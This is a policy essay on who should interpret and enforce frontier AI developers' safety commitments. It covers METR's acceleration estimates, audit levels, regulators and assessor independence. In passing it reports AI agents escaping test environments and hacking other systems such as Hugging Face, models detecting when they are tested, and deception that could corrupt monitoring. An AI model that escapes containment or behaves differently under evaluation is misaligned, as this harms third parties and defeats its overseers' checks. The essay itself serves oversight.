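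METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that redraws METR's chart, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. METR estimates that scores have been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which would put the earlier rate at about 15.3 points a year (29 ÷ 1.9). The ratio would reach 2 if the earlier rate were 14.5. Lowering the earlier rate by less than one point a year would therefore change the result from "not crossed" to "crossed".

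The choice of period can easily produce a difference of that size. In this example, the 29 points are dprkay's figure and the earlier history is invented. Before AI contributed much, a company's index rose by 6, 7 and 8 points in three successive half-years.

| Minimum length of an "extended" period | Fastest such period | Baseline per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 21 points in 18 months | 14 | 29 ÷ 14 = 2.07 |
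| 12 months | 15 points in 12 months | 15 | 29 ÷ 15 = 1.93 |
| 6 months | 8 points in 6 months | 16 | 29 ÷ 16 = 1.81 |

All three rows use the same scores. A company that would rather not cross the threshold has a reason to prefer the six-month rule, although one unusually good model could determine the measured pace over a period that short.

People could also disagree about when the baseline ends. Anthropic was fairly confident that its models' faster improvement in 2025 came mainly from causes other than AI, and METR thinks such causes probably played a part late that year. If so, the months of faster progress might be the fastest period without significant help from AI, and counting them would raise the baseline and lower the ratio. But Anthropic called its AI models "a key factor" in keeping the faster trend going through July 2026, so the part of the speed-up that owed little to AI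 may have been too short to count as an extended period.

Another possible reading, that AI must double progress by itself, is too strict because the policy requires only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the current pace is 1.9 times the baseline, AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline, short of the doubling this reading would require.

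The most important words are "observe or expect". A company at 1.9 that expects its next models to take it past 2 has already met the threshold. This wording makes sense because a test score can show faster research only after the research has happened. The August argument over 1.97 was therefore only partly relevant, since Anthropic had to consider what it expected as well as what it had measured.

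Anthropic relied on expected acceleration from future models when it said in its prospectus of 10 November that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner notes that it did not specify which models, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without some limit on how far ahead to look, a doubling expected in five years would count as much as one expected next month. METR could not easily substitute its own forecasts, because it could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

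### Disagreements about the measurement

Even if everyone accepted METR's baseline, the data could not distinguish 1.9 from 2. Bot Mutiny gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR said the drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

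Outsiders who use only public models will tend to get a lower figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 once METR added recent models that Anthropic was using internally. He thinks the public scores alone could still be read as a single jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace.

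The user dprkay tried a compromise, a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that it fitted METR's chart quite well. The difference between a jump and a steeper trend matters because a jump that came from building a larger model would not recur every year, and the threshold also requires a trend that seems likely to accelerate further. METR thinks its evidence rules out a jump alone, and the compromise still includes a substantial acceleration.

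All these figures are for well-specified tasks whose answers a computer can score. Nobody knows how well they apply to deciding which experiment to run. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR judged overall that the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

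With that much uncertainty, it makes little sense to treat 1.97 as meaningfully below two. METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out its own view that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Crossing the threshold would not have broken any promise, so if Anthropic did anything wrong in August, it was in how it described its position to readers who could not see the private report.

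### What the company has done since

In February, Anthropic removed its core promise to pause, and its plans for this threshold mostly involve closer supervision. Under a plan it calls "eyes on everything", it would record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic checks on whether its models behave as intended, and reports that outsiders review. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

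Some of this work was under way before the determination. Anthropic planned to build an internal method that would find ways around its safeguards better than the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

Zinner found no announcement of the determination outside the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned there that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it admitted that this had already happened, and eight days after that it declared the threshold met. Anthropic may have revised its wording so quickly because companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus.

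Anthropic took more visible steps on 30 November, when its chief executive proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI improving itself and announced voluntary measures at the company (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future AI. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports a six-week delay to the next model and the transfer of more than 100 staff to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in general releases.

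Amodei presented these measures, which the company hopes "to formalize over time", as first steps towards the legislation he wants. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already planned a policy framework on the pace of development in October. A fourteen-day wait is much easier to check than a doubling, provided somebody defines when the wait starts and what counts as improving future AI. Without those definitions, it is unclear whether a researcher who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training code on day three is breaking the rule.

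### The same evidence before three kinds of judge

An expert body with the ICRC's role would have published its reading of the threshold before anyone needed it, along with its reasons and the main objections. It could have said, for instance, that "extended" means at least twelve months and that expectations count if they concern the next year. It would not have announced whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have ignored the commentary, but would then have had to explain why it preferred a different reading.

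METR's reviews already have some of this influence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated research, though the order of events does not prove that METR caused the change.

Under the IAEA's division of labour, expert staff would report the estimate of 1.9, the interval and the dispute over the baseline, and a board would vote on the verdict. The board could borrow the test in Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement and ask whether the staff were "not able to verify" that progress had stayed below double. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the staff clearly could not verify that. The vote would settle Anthropic's formal status but would not make the estimate more precise. Members could also postpone the vote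 for reasons unrelated to the index, as the IAEA's Board postponed its report on Iran.

The OPCW's investigators would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that the pace had doubled. They would probably not have had such grounds for July, since most of the researchers who knew the data leaned toward thinking it had not. By October, most of METR's assessors thought that progress on well-specified tasks was likely running at about twice the old rate, so an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have believed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A judge deciding on the balance of probabilities might have disagreed, because METR's best estimate from the index was still 1.9, and on that measure alone the chance of a true doubling was probably a little under half. If the judge could also consider expected acceleration, it would have been easier to conclude that Anthropic had crossed the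 threshold, because METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

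## Choosing who judges AI developers

Nobody has yet set up a commentator, a voting board or an attribution team for AI. The candidates available now, or seriously proposed, are private assessors, regulators, courts, and bodies that the industry would run or the state would license. Five tests apply to each candidate: whether it has the legal power to say what a commitment means, whether it can get the evidence, whether it has the technical skill to understand that evidence, how quickly it works, and whether developers and their critics would both accept its answer.

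### Hiring a reviewer

A private assessor is the easiest judge to arrange, because a developer can hire one. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm that could carry out a compliance review. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) scored low on knowledge of AI and high on everything else. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research scored high on AI but had never done a compliance review. Law firms know how to interview staff, and legal privilege can keep their findings confidential, which benefits the client more than the public. The most promising option is for an accounting firm to lead the review, with an evaluation organisation working under it.

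The evidence comes in four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include internal reports and approval emails. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and meetings the reviewer attends, show what people do in practice. Technical sources include system logs and the reviewer's own tests. In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, the approval emails would probably show whether staff had assigned any. A reviewer would need the logs to find out why OpenAI's monitoring missed the July attack on Hugging Face.

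More access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

Besides grading a policy as written or against a list of controls, a reviewer can use a maturity scale. For example, if companies promise to forecast when their models will reach a threshold, one that hardly forecasts gets level one, while one that forecasts consistently and whose managers use the results gets level three. Homewood and colleagues think a maturity scale goes beyond what a compliance review needs. They also allow reviewers to report that they cannot determine whether a company complied with a commitment, and suggest that reviewers list the commitments that need clearer definitions. Reviewers making such a list could have identified "where appropriate and practicable" as a problem before anyone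 accused OpenAI of a breach.

In the cheapest version they describe, an accounting firm reads the structural documents and grades the policy as worded, and the company announces that a review took place. No release has to wait for the result. In the most thorough version, specialists join the accounting firm every year, use all four tiers of evidence and check a detailed list of controls. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Even then, the company could choose to act only on the findings it agrees with, and so keep the authority to decide what its policy means.

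### What an audit can rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader kind of audit that combines compliance review with adequacy review. Auditors would check a developer's safety claims against confidential evidence and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the idea, but the paper is unusually clear about what an audit can miss. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

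| Level | Typical length | What the auditors see | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One system, tested from outside, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Several systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
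| AAL-3 | Several years | Every model and process, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

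Their main worry is that an audit could accurately describe what it examined but still mislead people about the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models from which, according to California's complaint, OpenAI had deliberately left out safeguards that it puts in its public products. An AAL-1 audit of the public product could have been completely accurate and still missed the danger. At AAL-2, auditors examine more of the company and use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one in use. A similar check could have settled which model was behind Google's Deep Think in February.

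Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, but the OPCW's investigators drew no conclusion when Syria kept them out. The difference makes sense, because the OPCW was accusing someone of a chemical attack, whereas an auditor is vouching for a company and can decline to do so for anything it has not seen.

A private auditor cannot force a developer to accept its interpretation of a safety commitment, but a law can at least require an audit. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to pass such a law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, large frontier developers there will need an independent audit every year. How much those audits reveal will depend on their depth, since "audit" can describe either a few weeks of testing from outside or a year of work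 inside the company.

### Brussels and the research exemption

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of any candidate. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may appoint outside experts to do the testing, which adds to its technical skill. A company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, where the Court of Justice makes the final ruling on what the Act means.

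The first big test of the Act may depend on whether it applies at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought a research exemption put such testing outside the Act.

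The text of the Act gives these lawyers considerable support. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before then. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were experimental, and no customer could buy them.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing that a developer arranges outside the laboratory to collect data. An escape from a closed environment is hard to fit into that definition, even though the agents reached real computers.

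The Commission has a better argument in its July 2025 guidelines, which treat everything a provider builds on one large initial training run as the same model. If the experimental versions descended from a model already on sale, the testing did not happen "before" that model reached the market. The developers' records show whether the versions descended from such a model. But the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, so the Court could reject the argument even if the facts support the Commission.

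If the exemption applies, the Act has a serious gap, because a company could face European scrutiny for a chatbot but none for a more dangerous model it is still testing.

### State regulators and Congress

In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million. Developers will write the frameworks that the state later interprets, as they do under California's SB 53.

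Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. They would divide interpretive authority differently:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The developer's own policy would probably remain the most detailed text, and the developer would remain its first interpreter.
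- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The regulator would decide what counts as safe enough, and the developer would have to persuade it.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators would see the facts at first hand, and courts would decide liability. In those cases the meaning of a company's promise might hardly matter, because the injured party would not need to prove that the company broke one.

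None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a federal regulator could approve a release that California considered a breach of the developer's published policy. That would be awkward for the developer, but it would also prevent one lenient regulator from settling the matter for everyone.

### How a promise becomes a misleading statement

Consumer protection law already lets officials judge a developer's words without a new regulator. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that affects their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Applied to a safety promise, the reasoning goes like this:

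1. Find the factual claim inside the promise. "We monitor every test" describes what the company does now. "We will pause if the model becomes dangerous" describes an intention, and it misleads if the company never had that intention. "Safety is our priority" probably claims nothing that a court can check.
2. Ask what a reasonable reader would understand, whatever the company privately meant.
3. Ask whether the claim mattered, for instance to a hospital choosing which company's model to use.
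4. Compare the claim with what the company did.

The FTC built much of its work on privacy this way. From the late 1990s, with no general privacy law to enforce, it treated companies' own privacy policies as claims about how they handled people's data. Facebook settled such a case and accepted an order in 2012, then agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking it. A first deception case usually ends with an order and no large fine, but the company must then obey the order and cannot rewrite it.

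The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil demands, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the FTC asked for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards. It needs both because the incident documents may contradict claims made in the marketing. The FTC also plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If outside assessors have to hand over their notes, developers may tell them less.

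State attorneys general can use similar laws. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced the first such case, which accuses OpenAI of hiding ChatGPT's risks. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits with overlapping claims. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. OpenAI pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

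Those suits are mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users, not frontier safety policies. But some of the states also want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that request would be writing a safety commitment and would then have to decide what "aligned" means, which researchers disagree about.

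California's November suit is closer to a dispute about a frontier policy. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. These assurances describe current practice, so they easily pass the first step. The state will have more trouble with the third step if the assurances appeared mainly in technical documents that few customers read.

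Deception law is also limited because it makes companies liable for the difference between what they say and what they do. A developer that had openly warned it could not contain its agents would have a much better defence, although its agents would be no less dangerous. If courts relied on deception alone, a developer's safest legal course would be to say as little as the law allows. California has also pleaded public nuisance, which does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone.

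### A promise made to the attorney general

OpenAI's agreement with California rests on a different legal power, the authority of state attorneys general to supervise what charities do with their assets. OpenAI began as a charity, so when it wanted to restructure its business in 2025, it needed California and Delaware not to object. In a letter quoted by MLex (2025), the two attorneys general told OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it.

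Under the terms that followed in October, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee can therefore overrule management's reading of the safety policy, but it is still part of OpenAI. The attorney general's office, as a party to the agreement, could ask a court to enforce it.

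EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, thinks the OpenAI agreement does too little to protect the nonprofit's mission. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes the coalition's May 2026 letter, which asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The coalition could only ask, because an agreement of this kind depends on one elected official's willingness to use it.

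### Self-policing and licensed bodies

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes its main pledges. The companies pledged to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and set up board committees to study the results. The accord adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

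Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise. Such a committee could become the accord's interpreter if it published its readings.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises one of them by asking who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is fair because "independent" could mean anything from a firm with no other business at the company to one that also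 advises its management.

The accord may have more legal effect than its signatories expect. Each company has told the public that an outside auditor will check its controls. If one of them never hires an auditor, or hires one and shows it nothing, the FTC could treat the pledge as deceptive. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the AI task force that Trump created in October.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that American brokers must join if they deal with the public. It writes rules, examines its members' books, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI version could define "deployment" once for every member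 and send examiners to check that members comply. Membership would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that a government commission license competing private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and submit to regular audits. In return, courts would not hold the developer liable when other people misused its models to cause harm, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. The private body would interpret its own standards, and the government would judge only whether that body was doing its job.

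Critics of both ideas fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. A FINRA for AI would get its money and most of its experts from the industry. In Ball's scheme, the licensed bodies would compete for developers' business, which would give each a reason to interpret its standards leniently.

Defenders reply, fairly, that government agencies get captured too and often know less about the technology. They add that the state could revoke a lax body's licence, making its certificates worthless. That threat is weaker than it looks, because revoking the licence would remove liability protection from every developer the body had certified, including the careful ones. Officials would hesitate to do that over one bad audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the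 accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It could set standards with the government's approval and withdraw accreditation from a single audit firm, which is a more usable sanction. The industry would still have influence, but someone outside it would have a reason to read the auditors' work.

### Would an expert commentary help?

A standing group of experts could also publish a commentary on the terms that recur in AI commitments, as the ICRC does for the Geneva Conventions. Developers could ignore it. Anthropic, for example, could have ignored a commentary on what "extended" periods of progress means. But courts could use it to decide how a reasonable reader would have understood a commitment.

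The analogy is limited because every state has joined the same Geneva Conventions, whereas each developer writes its own policy. A commentator on "high" risk at OpenAI would be explaining one company's terms. The ICRC can also spend five years on a volume, while a frontier safety policy may change twice in one year. No one in AI has the ICRC's reputation for neutrality, and most people with the necessary knowledge have worked for a developer, been paid by one or campaigned against one.

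A commentary would therefore be most useful on words that several developers or laws share, such as "catastrophic risk" in state statutes, or "independent" and "external auditor" in the White House accord. It could begin with perhaps twenty terms, date every version and print the main objections next to each interpretation. Its writers should stay out of particular cases, because developers would stop discussing drafting problems with people who might later accuse them of a breach.

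### Dividing the five questions

| Candidate | Legal power to interpret | Access to evidence | Technical skill | Speed | Likely acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviewer or auditor | None unless a law or contract grants it | Whatever the developer agrees to show | High at evaluation organisations, low at accounting firms | Weeks to months | Developers trust a firm they chose; critics are wary of it |
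| European Commission | Strong, subject to the EU's courts | Can demand documents and test models | Can appoint experts | Months to years | Critics want more enforcement; developers dispute its reach |
| FTC or state attorney general | Can allege a breach; usually needs a court or a settlement | Can compel documents, often after a fight | Limited without hired experts | Months to file, years to finish | Mixed, since the officials answer to politicians or voters |
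| Court | Final | What the parties bring | Low | Years | High, even among losers |
| FINRA-style or licensed body | As much as a statute gives it | Good if examinations are compulsory | High | Weeks to months | Developers like the expertise; critics fear capture |
| Expert commentary | None | Public documents | High | Before the dispute | Depends on its authors |

The candidates with the most skill have the least authority, and the courts, which have the most authority, are slow and need others to explain the technology to them. That is a good reason to divide the work. For the five questions that make up a dispute, a workable division would be:

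1. The commentary supplies a default meaning, and the regulator says at the start of a case whether it accepts that meaning.
2. An accredited auditor establishes what happened.
3. The regulator decides whether it was a breach and publishes its reasons.
4. The regulator, which can compel testimony, also decides who was responsible.
5. The regulator proposes the penalty or the remedy, and a court hears any appeal, including on the meaning of the words.

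The auditor would be in a similar position to the IAEA's inspectors. It could report that staff had assigned no risk tier without declaring that the company broke the law, so it would have less reason to soften the report. The regulator would not need as much technical expertise as the developer's engineers, because it would start from facts that specialists had checked. The court would come last and hear few cases.

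Dividing the work can cause delays. After finding Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, the IAEA's Board waited almost fifteen months before reporting it to the Security Council, and an AI regulator could also delay acting on an embarrassing audit. The regulator should therefore have a deadline, perhaps 60 days from the auditor's report, and should have to publish an answer even if it finds no breach. Disputed terms also have to be settled before the audit, because the meaning of a word like "deployment" determines which records the auditor needs.

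In the dispute over OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers, the regulator would first have decided whether the framework required OpenAI to publish a tier for each model. An auditor would then have checked whether anyone had assigned a tier to GPT-6 Astra, which might have taken a few days with access to the relevant emails. OpenAI could still have appealed, but its appeal would have had to address a named document and a dated decision.

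## Keeping the judge independent of those it judges

An auditor who only establishes facts can still decide a case, because the regulator has nothing to rule on if the auditor never sees the log that shows what a model did. A developer has a strong interest in who the auditor is and what the auditor sees, and it can influence both without bribing anyone. Somebody has to choose the auditor, define and pay for the work, open the files, clear the report for publication and decide whether to invite the same auditors back. Under the arrangements OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026, the developer controlled most of these steps. Some auditors may also want a job at the company later.

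### Choosing the assessor

In international arbitration, each side usually appoints one of the arbitrators. It is hard to tell from real cases whether the appointment itself affects an arbitrator, because the parties pick people who already sympathise with them. To avoid this problem, Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev used an invented dispute between an investor and a state in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017). They asked about 250 arbitration professionals how much of the winner's legal costs the loser should pay, and varied at random which side had supposedly appointed each of them. Participants who believed the winner had appointed them awarded it more of its costs. Merely belonging to a side seems to have been enough to influence them, since the appointment was imaginary and no future fees depended on their answers.

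In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found that judges voted for their own states about 90 per cent of the time. They also found strong evidence that judges favoured states about as wealthy as their own. A state that has a case before the Court but no judge of its nationality may appoint a judge for that case, and it may choose a lawyer who already agrees with it. Because the study is observational, it cannot separate the effect of such selection from loyalty.

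Both studies concern people who decide between two parties, whereas an AI assessor examines one company. The effect could be weaker for an assessor because there is no opposing party to rule against, or stronger because there is no fellow panelist appointed by another side. Arbitrators could be kept from knowing who appointed them, but an assessor working in Anthropic's office knows who granted them access. The practical safeguard is for a neutral body to assign assessors from an accredited list, with the developer allowed a few objections.

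Those objections need limits. OpenAI must approve each staff member that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sends to work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are good reasons to turn someone down, but Iran also had a right under its agreement to reject inspectors, and it used that right to bar some of the IAEA's most experienced ones. A company that keeps objecting to people who know its systems well, or who have criticised it, is probably abusing the screening.

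The finding about wealth suggests that a shared background can also matter. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit, and answers the title's question with "No." That goes too far. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, which a captured reviewer would not publish. The field is also small enough that a rule excluding everyone with friends at a developer would rule out many of the available experts. A developer's assessors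 should at least disclose such ties, and those with the closest ties should assess a different company.

### Paying the assessor

The best evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 plants, about half of which stayed under the old system. The other half got a package of changes:

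- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the arrangement and not from hiring better people.

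The Gujarat example carries over to AI quite well in one respect. The old audit contracts did not have to reward false readings, because an auditor who reported the truth could expect the plant to hire someone else the next year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that "no payment is ever contingent on the results" of an assessment. That rules out paying for a favorable result, but a company could still decline to rehire an assessor who reported an unfavorable one, and this is the kind of influence that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

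Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. The researchers tested the changes as a package, so nobody knows whether random assignment would work without the re-checks. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers and a handful of organisations able to assess them. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again, but it is less obvious how to repeat a judgement that a model is unlikely to escape control. The second team could still rerun tests on a saved copy of the model, or reread a random sample of the logs, and compare its conclusions with the first team's.

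AI assessors are funded in different ways. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies or gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it uses significant free computing credit from the companies it assesses, and losing that would hurt its research. Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, which covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly. The two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this area over five years, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither arrangement exists yet. The IAEA's members already pay into a common budget, so no state hires its own inspectors.

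If paid assessors keep finding that models fall just short of a threshold, someone should repeat the measurements. This is the warning sign from Gujarat, and it would be easy to look for.

### Defining the job and opening the files

For years, outside testers mostly received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also comes from how a company uses and monitors its models internally, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. Models are also increasingly able to detect when they are being tested.

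In September 2026, leading developers therefore promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic began on 15 October with six people from METR. It gave them company hardware, workspace and roughly the same access as its own risk team. According to 春夏冬's report, Anthropic also encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The team works under an enforceable contract, and the rest of METR has no access to what the team learns.

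Anthropic excluded a few categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of its models. It explained that evaluators also work with competitors, as bank examiners do, and that architecture details are sensitive if leaked but usually matter little to a risk assessment. Staff can share those details with special approval. The exclusion seems reasonable, but the comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look better than it is, because examiners have the authority of the state and a bank cannot stop an examination by ending a contract.

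In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but finds that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. Transluce agrees that its own terms fall short and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks to examine a few models, selected internal tests and many transcripts, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for more.

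An assessor who has to ask for each document needs to know it exists. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report without being embedded. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. That is generous by the standards of the field, but someone with a login could have answered some of those questions in an afternoon and might have found things nobody had thought to ask about.

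The best safeguard for the judge's independence is a public record of every request it makes and the developer's answer. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If refusals cluster around one subject, readers would know where to look next, even if they never see the documents.

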